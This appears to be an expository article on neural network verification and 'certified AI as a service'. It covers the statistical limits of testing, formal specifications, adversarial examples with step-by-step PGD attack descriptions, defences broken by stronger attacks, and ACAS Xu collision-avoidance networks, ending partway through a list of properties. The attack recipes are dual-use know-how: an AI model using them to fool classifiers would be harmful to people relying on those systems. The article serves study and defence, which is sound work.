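# Certified AI as a service: why test-set performance cannot establish that a neural network is safe on unseen inputs

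## What a test set can and cannot show about a neural network

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts little by little until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples. DNNs classify photographs, read medical scans, help to steer vehicles and generate text. Developers mostly judge a finished network by running it on examples that were not used in training and counting its mistakes.

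Neural network verification grew out of formal methods, which computer scientists use to prove programs correct. A verifier takes a network and a statement about a whole set of inputs, often an infinite one, and tries to prove the statement or find an input that violates it. "Certified AI as a service" would let developers who don't know formal methods submit a model and a requirement, and get back a certificate or a repaired model. Parts of this already exist as research tools and commercial products. Ordinary testing can already establish a lot about a network, so the value of building the rest depends on what testing can't establish.

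### The function and its test set

A neural network with m inputs and n outputs is a function f from lists of m numbers to lists of n numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear step. The most common such step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on proof methods for deep neural networks, uses an example network small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2. Its middle layer computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2). The outputs are o0 = h1 + h2 + 0.5 and o1 = 2·h1 − h2 − 1, and the network chooses the class with the larger output. For the input (0.3, 0.4), h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0, so the outputs are 1.2 and 0.4, and the network chooses class 0.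 A network for photographs does the same kind of arithmetic with thousands of inputs and often millions of weights.

To train a classifier, developers collect inputs labelled with the right answers, set some aside as the test set and fit the weights to the rest. Standards for high-assurance software, such as EN 50128 for railways, usually presuppose an implementation that someone can check against a specification. Researchers who work on such checks point out on their website, Logical Hacking, that a neural network has no human-readable implementation of that kind, so the natural way to check one is to run it and look at the outputs.

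### What a good score supports

A neural network's true error rate, p, is the chance that it makes a mistake on the next image from the source that will supply it in use. If a test set contains 10,000 images drawn independently from that source, and nobody tuned the network on them, the share it gets wrong is a fair estimate of p. Standard statistical methods give the estimate's margin of error.

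Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest tool, limits the chance that the observed error rate differs from the true rate by t or more to at most 2·exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of tests. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, t is about 1.4 percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution, the exact law for counts of independent passes and failures, and is much tighter when errors are rare. If a network makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality places the true error rate between 3.6% and 6.4%, and Clopper–Pearson places it between about 4.6% and 5.4%. Neither calculation requires any knowledge of what is inside the network. Such an estimate may be enough for an application that sorts holiday photographs.

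If the network makes no mistakes on n tests, the upper limit on its true error rate at 95% confidence is very nearly 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean tests when the true rate is p, equal to 0.05. The exact calculation matters here because Hoeffding's inequality would give about 1.2% for 10,000 clean tests, a limit some forty times looser. For a camera system that handles 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, the limits are as follows.

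| Failure-free tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that this limit allows at 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 320 an hour |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 32 an hour |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | one every three hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | one in about 9,300 hours |

A perfect score on 10,000 images is therefore compatible with about 32 failures an hour or with none, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases. In *CAREER*, the summary of a research project on machines that act in the physical world, Bak observes that superior performance 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable where safety is at stake. At 30 images a second, an error rate of 0.1% means 108 errors an hour.

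The bottom row of the table would require more than three years of continuous video, with a reliable label on every frame. In practice it would require even more, because the formula assumes independent samples and consecutive frames are nearly identical.

### Every input, and inputs from elsewhere

An error rate is an average, weighted by how often each input occurs. According to a talk abstract from the CMU Robotics Institute, low error rates "say nothing about the ways in which errors manifest". Two networks can both have a 1% error rate even if one makes its mistakes at random and the other fails on every photograph of a cyclist at dusk, provided such photographs make up 1% of the source.

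A test set is even further from establishing a claim about every input. Digital images are finite in number, so all of them could in principle be tested, but even the slight variants of a single image are too many to test in practice. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 255. If each value can change by up to 8 in either direction, which a viewer would barely notice, it has up to 17 possible settings (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255), and the image has up to 17^3072 variants, or about 10^3780. If each value can change by only 1 in either direction, there are still up to about 10^1466 variants.

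Random sampling from the neighbourhood gives an error rate for random changes, but it is a poor way to find a fault that occurs only with a particular pattern of changes. If a failure required each of the 3,072 values to move in a particular direction, a random variant would match the pattern less than once in 10^1005 tries.

The average is least informative when an adversary can compute the pattern instead of relying on chance. An altered image that ordinary photography would almost never produce adds essentially nothing to p, but it matters as soon as somebody can construct it. A network could score 100% even if every test image had a failing image very close to it. This is a practical concern because image classifiers that pass their tests do fail on slightly altered images, known as adversarial examples.

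Inputs can also change without an attacker, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car enters a country with different road signs. The confidence interval applies only to the source that supplied the test images, so a claim about another source needs its own evidence.

### The same difficulty in ordinary software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures in aircraft controls long before DNNs. The limit they quote most often is one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend so strict a limit with a fleet calculation. At that rate, the probability of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime is still about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

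In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which worked out what it would take to confirm a figure of this kind by running the software. They treated the program as a black box that receives inputs at a steady rate and has the same small chance p of producing a wrong output on each one, so the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, a single copy would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten copies.

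At ten inputs a second, the requirement amounts to a failure rate of 2.78 × 10^−15 per input. Testing a deep neural network three billion times without a failure would fall short of establishing that rate by a factor of about 360,000.

Testing would still take too long if the program were fixed after each failure. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing, but a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has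 to establish the correct answer to each input.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for t0 hours without a failure, the chance that it survives a further t hours is t0/(t0 + t). When t equals t0, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another thousand. To expect a median of 10^9 hours before the next failure, the observer must first have seen 10^9 hours without one.

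Engineers also know who wrote the software and how the team's earlier products performed, but Littlewood and Strigini find that this knowledge helps less than one would like. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and one began with no opinion of it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, far below the near-certainty required. In another of their examples, an observer who requires a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must, in effect, already believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

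Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged the basic message of the earlier work still valid. They objected, however, to readers who had taken from it a fixed limit on what anyone could ever demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10^−4. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. Cheaper computing had meanwhile made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the test harness and to the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each output is right. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

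This reasoning applies to DNNs almost unchanged, because the calculations use only counts of passes and failures, regardless of what produced them. If anything, DNNs are harder to test. Running a network on another million images takes little effort, but a person usually has to judge whether its outputs for photographs are correct. The test cases must also match the inputs in operation statistically, which is harder to achieve for a camera on a public road than for an air pressure sensor.

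### Requirements for inputs that nobody tested

In their monograph, Singh and colleagues start from a requirement that the network behave in a certain way on all inputs of a certain kind, whereas the 1993 papers start from a failure rate. Normal practice is to run the network on a finite sample of these inputs. The results guarantee nothing about the remaining inputs, which can be extremely numerous and, they add, may include ones that are common in real use, so the concern extends beyond one-in-a-billion events. They conclude that checking the whole set by proof is a more reliable measure of safety than the usual empirical methods.

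They state a requirement as a pair of conditions, called a specification. The precondition φ describes the inputs that the specification covers. The postcondition ψ describes the outputs that are acceptable for them. Write f(φ) for the set of all outputs that the network produces as its input ranges over φ. Verification means showing that

f(φ) ⊆ ψ,

in words, that every one of those outputs is acceptable. The set φ may be infinite, and the proof covers all of it at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, describes this as an answer "with a certificate rather than a test-set score".

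In a local specification, φ is the set of inputs around one sample input. Singh and colleagues give the example of a test photograph that the network correctly labels "car". Here φ contains every rotation of the photograph by up to d degrees, and ψ requires the label "car" for all of them. The property is called local robustness when ψ requires the network to assign the same class to every input within a given distance of the sample. A global specification covers a whole region of the input space and is not centred on a sample.

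Global specifications give the stronger guarantee, but they are very hard to write for images. A person can set meaningful limits on inputs such as distances and speeds, but a pixel has no meaning by itself, and nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that contain a stop sign. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and requiring that whenever g detects one, the network being verified, f, must brake. The proof then holds for every image, but it relies on g to identify the stop signs, and the evidence that g does this correctly comes largely from a test set. The paper recommends at least training g on different data from f to avoid shared errors.

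Proofs of local specifications also leave statistical uncertainty about new inputs. Suppose a verifier proves robustness around each of 10,000 test images. Each proof covers every input in an enormous neighbourhood, which no amount of sampling could do. But the 10,000 images are still a sample, so by the calculation given earlier, the chance that the proof fails for the next image from the same source could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The same margin applies to certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

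Robustness also does not mean that the answer is right. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) stresses that a robustness certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the class, but does not guarantee that the class is correct. Even an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust but useless. Only labelled examples reveal this problem, so a test set is still needed.

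A weaker step in the monograph's argument is the claim that, of two networks with equal test accuracy and speed, the one that satisfies more specifications is better because it is less likely to misbehave in deployment. That follows only if the specifications resemble what goes wrong in deployment. If they describe tiny changes to single pixels but the network's failures are caused by fog, proving more of them may bring no benefit. Much therefore depends on who writes φ and ψ. *AutoSpec* (2024) describes the need for hand-written specifications as a limit on current verification. It generates specifications from data instead, and reports better results than experts' specifications in four domains. However, specifications learned from data inherit the data's gaps to some degree.

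### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier can return one of three answers. It may report that the specification holds, and can then supply a certificate that others can check independently. It may return a counterexample, which is an input in φ whose output violates ψ. Or it may return "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. Without soundness, a verifier's certificate does not guarantee that the specification holds. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the specification is true. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" even though the specification is true.

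The two-input network from the monograph shows how that happens. Let φ be the square in which x1 lies within 0.3 of 0.3 and x2 within 0.3 of 0.4, and let ψ require o0 > o1, so that the class stays the same. The method that needs the least computation calculates lower and upper bounds layer by layer. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.1 and 1.3 and the difference x1 − x2 between −0.7 and 0.5, so h1 lies between 0.1 and 1.3 and h2 between 0 and 0.5. Then o0 lies between 0.6 and 2.3, and o1 between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so the verifier must return "unknown".

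Yet the specification is true. The gap between the outputs, o0 − o1, is 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2. Since h1 never exceeds 1.3 and h2 is never negative, the gap is always at least 0.2. The interval calculation could not show this because it combined the lowest o0, which needs h1 = 0.1, with the highest o1, which needs h1 = 1.3, and no input produces both. Singh and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes that record how quantities vary together, to guarantee a gap of just over 0.11. This is less than the true 0.2 but enough to prove the specification.

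This sort of precision takes computing time. A complete verifier can go further by cutting φ into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately until no piece remains in doubt, but the number of pieces can grow very large. Even for plain ReLU networks, deciding robustness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, users give a complete verifier a time limit, and when it runs out the answer is again "unknown". In an example from the documentation of MathWorks, which sells engineering software, the company's tool checked 500 inputs to a network trained for robustness and reported 493 verified, 2 violated and 5 unproven in 257.3 seconds. The share of inputs that were robust is therefore between 98.6% and 99.6%.

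When a verifier cannot produce a proof, it may instead give a statistical guarantee, which is a claim with a stated margin of error. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes this among the possible results. Like testing, a statistical guarantee relies on sampling, but with the specification fixed in advance and the inputs deliberately drawn from φ.

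Littlewood and Strigini were also cautious about proofs. Programs that produce proofs contain bugs, and in 2011 the two researchers complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and either may differ from its description. For a DNN, a mismatch with the product is less of a concern because the analysis can use the same weights as the product, but the surroundings may still differ. For example, a specification about pixel values doesn't establish whether mud on the lens changes the pixels by more than φ allows.

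They also distinguished two kinds of evidence that cannot be converted into each other, which helps in comparing a certificate with a test score. Evidence that a class of faults is absent raises the probability that the software is perfect in that respect, but it does not yield a failure rate such as 10^−9. Testing does yield a failure rate, though it can hardly ever support a claim of perfection.

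### What a certification service would deliver

In the simplest version of certified AI as a service, a developer uploads a network and states a requirement, such as that the predicted class must not change when the brightness varies by up to 5%. The service translates this into φ and ψ and runs a verifier. Standard file formats already exist for networks (ONNX) and specifications (VNN-LIB). If the proof succeeds, the developer receives a certificate, which here means the proved statement. Huang and colleagues use "certification" in the older industrial sense of a manufacturer demonstrating to an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that a product behaves correctly. A proof might be evidence in that process, which is more generally called conformity assessment, but it does not replace it.

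If the proof fails, the developer will want to improve the network. In the monograph's development cycle, someone repairs the model, for instance by further training, and checks it again, until the balance of accuracy, safety and speed is acceptable. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) aims to avoid this loop by using a solver to search directly for weights that satisfy the specification, while keeping the network's behaviour as close as possible to the original. Either way, the repaired model must be run on the test set again, because a repair can reduce accuracy. If the inputs drift away from the training data after release, experts write new specifications and the checking starts over.

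Several obstacles make this hard to offer as an ordinary online service. Most verifiers need the network's weights, which many companies don't want to share, and methods that work without them give only probabilistic guarantees. In *Singh Ready to Prove Deep Neural Networks Can Be Safe and Reliable* (Seidlitz, 2023), Gagandeep Singh, first author of the monograph, says that industrial pipelines would have to run a verifier hundreds of thousands of times, and that the tool starts from scratch for each new pair of network and specification. Expertise is also scarce. Huan Zhang, who leads the development of the verifier α,β-CROWN, called obtaining formal guarantees "a very involved process" in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He thought it overkill for advertising and product recommendations but essential for aircraft and medical devices.

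In 2022 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $255,391 to a small-business project in State College, Pennsylvania, for the first commercial prototype of a "certification service for DNNs" (deep neural networks). The service was meant to protect against backdoors, which are hidden patterns that an attacker plants during training to trigger errors later. Customers would have learned whether a model showed signs of this tampering, which is a narrower question than whether the model meets their own requirements.

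## Image classifiers that pass their tests and fail on slightly altered images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep networks with low test error misclassify images that look the same as images they get right. The researchers took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network classify x + r as l. Finding the smallest r exactly is too hard when the network is large, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l). The loss falls as the network's score for l rises, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They varied c until they found a small change that worked.

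They succeeded with every image they tried. In one experiment they trained three networks on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks got about 2% of the test images wrong, but 100% of the altered versions, although the typical change per pixel was only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the paper's main illustration an ostrich.

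Random changes had far less effect. Two of the digit networks made no errors on training images with random noise of size 0.1, but misclassified every image when the changes were computed to fool them, even though those changes were only about 0.06 in size. Images altered to fool one network also often fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images in half and trained a network on each half. When they took images computed to fool the first network and scaled the changes up to 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of that size.

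*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) said these results suggest that classifiers with excellent test performance have not learned the concepts behind the labels. It also noted that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause.

### Searching with the gradient

Most later attacks use a simpler search called projected gradient descent (PGD). During training, a program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed, gives the response to a small change in each pixel. The list of these pixel responses is the gradient. The program attacks an image with correct label y, within a perturbation radius ε, as follows.

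1. Start at the image itself or at a random point no more than ε away from it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and check whether the class has changed.

In symbols, one round is x ← Π(x + α·sgn(∇L)), where sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and Π is the projection.

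The two-input network from the previous section is small enough to attack by hand. It predicts class 0 as long as the gap between its outputs, 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2, is positive. Around the input (0.3, 0.4), no change of up to 0.3 alters the class, but a search with a radius of 0.5 can find one that does. The gap starts at 0.8, and raising either input lowers it. With steps of 0.2, the search moves to (0.5, 0.6), where the gap is 0.4, and then to (0.7, 0.8), where it is 0. The third step overshoots the permitted range, and the projection brings it back to (0.8, 0.9). There the outputs are 2.2 and 2.4, so the network predicts class 1.

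A search that began at (−0.15, 0.1), also within the radius, would miss the adversarial example. Both middle-layer values are zero there and stay zero under small changes, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. This is why attackers restart PGD from many random points, and why a failed attack is only weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to images altered to fool them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a digit-recognition network whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% when the images were altered by a single large gradient step. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for attack-resistant networks, includes an ordinarily trained network for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that network classifies 94.78%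 of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.0% under attack.

### Training on the attacked images

Mądry and colleagues proposed to put the attack inside the training. They wrote the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of permitted changes, L for the loss and E for the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the developer's: find weights for which even that change does little harm. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network.

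In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so the method, called adversarial training, uses PGD instead. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 out of 255. At every training step they ran seven rounds of PGD on the current images, then adjusted the weights to classify the altered images correctly. The trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly after the attack, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps.

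To support using PGD as a stand-in, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for a handful of images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

That evidence comes from a finite number of trials, as does any robust accuracy measured by attack. PGD tries a few dozen points around each image, or a few thousand with restarts. The measured accuracy can only fall as the search gets more thorough. On Mądry's digit network, it fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the PGD loss as an underestimate of the true worst case, so training on that loss gives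 no certifiable guarantee. Certified training, which a later section covers, replaces the PGD loss with a proved overestimate.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

Between 2016 and 2020 researchers published many defences and then broke most of them. Defensive distillation, an early example, withstood existing attacks until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger ones and found that it gave little protection.

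The best-known evaluation of published defences is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a proof. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient that PGD follows, which kept PGD from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's designers had set.

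One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged in the forward direction, but computed the gradient as if the encoding varied smoothly with the pixel value. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, the designers had reported 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than Mądry's method achieves without the encoding.

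Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and paddings and reduced accuracy to 0%. The two defences that performed as claimed were Mądry's adversarial training, at 47% accuracy, and a variant of it whose designers had claimed much lower accuracy.

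Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a spoiled gradient, such as random sampling finding adversarial examples where PGD finds none. They warned that the list might not catch every case, but researchers began to use it as a pass-or-fail test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some spoiled gradients show none of the listed symptoms.

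In 2020, researchers were still testing their own defences with settings they chose themselves, which was a problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

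They ran it on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding those with random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and one digit network fell from 64.25% to zero. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost only three points and ended at 44.04%.

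Using varied attacks mattered a great deal. One network had 89.48% accuracy against the first version of PGD but 0.00% against the second, which differs mainly in the loss it maximises. The first version uses the usual loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident, so a developer can accidentally defeat that attack by training a network with very large output scores. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

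For one of the digit networks in the comparison, a verifier had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust. AutoAttack failed to cause a misclassification on 93.96%, so the true share of robust images lies between those two figures. For the networks without proofs, AutoAttack gives only the upper bound.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Progress since then has been slow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry's network to 71% over six years, and that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

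*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the state of the field as of July 2026, using all 186 adversarially trained networks on the four *RobustBench* leaderboards it studied. The newest of these networks dates from 2024. The table shows the most robust network for each collection alongside the best ordinary network.

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy of the same network | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
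|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of the unaltered images, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify roughly another 18%. The leading networks are large. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a much smaller design and lists a 2020 method with 81.11% accuracy on unaltered images and 50.09% robust accuracy.

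Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and Bunzel's main complaint is that papers rarely report this loss. The last column of the table overstates it, because the best ordinary networks often use different designs and more data. When he matched the networks as closely as he could, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest of the four leaderboards to 17.5 on the hardest. About half of those comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one.

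A perfect score may not be the right target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. Its small study with human participants may explain the limit, because the original label no longer matched what people saw in roughly 10% of the attacked images. If this result holds up, a change of 8 out of 255 sometimes alters what a picture shows, and a specification that requires the original label is wrong in those cases.

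### New photographs from the same source

Someone has to compute an adversarial example. A milder test is to collect new images by the original rules and see whether a classifier's score holds. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to the image-sharing site Flickr in a similar period to the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

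Every network tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, far below the original 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 98.6%. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. They should have lost the most if the drop came from overfitting to the old test sets, because researchers had been tuning networks against the same images for almost ten years. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test set was close to 1.69 times accuracy on the old one minus 72.7 points, so each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet, it corresponded to 1.1 points. The order of the networks barely changed. ImageNet's former leader came third and the network previously in fourth place came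 first, while AlexNet stayed 64th out of 65.

This is strong evidence in favour of test sets. A developer who used the old scores to choose between two networks would nearly always have chosen correctly, even though the test sets had been reused for a decade, which textbooks warn against. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that this reuse had caused a drop of about the same number of points for every network, but such a drop would leave their ranking largely unchanged.

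The scores predicted the error rate much less reliably. Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder than the originals, so they varied the rule for selecting them. For each ImageNet photograph, they knew what share of workers had said it showed the class in question. When they matched that share to the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they used only the photographs that the most workers had picked, it was 2.1 points higher. The labels were correct in both new sets, so changing the selection rule shifted average accuracy by about 14 points.

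On the new CIFAR-10 images, Mądry's adversarially trained network fell almost exactly on the same line as the others. Its resistance to worst-case pixel changes did not make it more reliable on new photographs, which is a reason to be cautious about treating local robustness as a measure of general reliability.

### Whether rare inputs matter

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why a network can pass its test and still have these faults. Adversarial examples may be so improbable that they hardly ever occur in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it. If so, an engineer might reasonably ignore them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a version of this view, in which a network should never meet inputs outside the range of normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular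 behaviour on them.

The objection fails where somebody gains from an error, though it seems right for sorting holiday photographs. Mądry and colleagues had uses such as face recognition and malware detection in mind. Keeping a network's weights secret gives only partial protection, because adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Adversarial images computed on a separately trained copy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network reduced the original's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%.

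It is harder to judge how much these failures matter for safety when there is no attacker, because rain and sensor noise are not chosen to cause errors, and random noise did little to the 2013 networks. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian, and Kaulen and colleagues mention systems that advise unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres. For cases like these, the better argument for proof is the one from aircraft software in the previous section, where failures must be rarer than any test can confirm. A proof removes the need to estimate how likely a failure is, but only for the changes it covers.

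If a network only has to handle normal inputs, somebody also has to define which inputs are normal. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this can rarely be done precisely, so people who write specifications usually settle for small regions around known examples.

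## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks proved safe over whole ranges of inputs

A specification for a whole region of inputs is easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to replace a table that took up too much memory.

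### A table too large for the aircraft

The designers of ACAS Xu had a program score each possible manoeuvre in advance for millions of encounters, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the encounter it is in. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Leaving out entries where the scores vary smoothly makes it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 600 million numbers still take up over 2 GB. Modern computers can easily handle that, but certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version small enough for older hardware, under about 120 MB.

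Decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table about the best advisory in over 6% of cases. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB, but it also only approximated the table, and the best two scores are often so close that a small error swaps their order. Julian and colleagues therefore used a training loss that penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another look better. This raised the share of turn advisories that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation, because it smooths out jumps between neighbouring entries.

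One large network took too long to run, so the designers trained 45 smaller ones. Each handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in total. All 45 networks together fit into less than 3 MB.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
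|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −π to π |
| v_own | the aircraft's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | the intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

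### Requirements written as inequalities

A phrase such as "an intruder less than 1,800 feet away and directly ahead" translates directly into limits on ρ and θ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such requirements for the prototype networks. All ten are global specifications, and three of them are:

- **Property 1.** If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit. For all inputs with ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, the score is at most 1,500.
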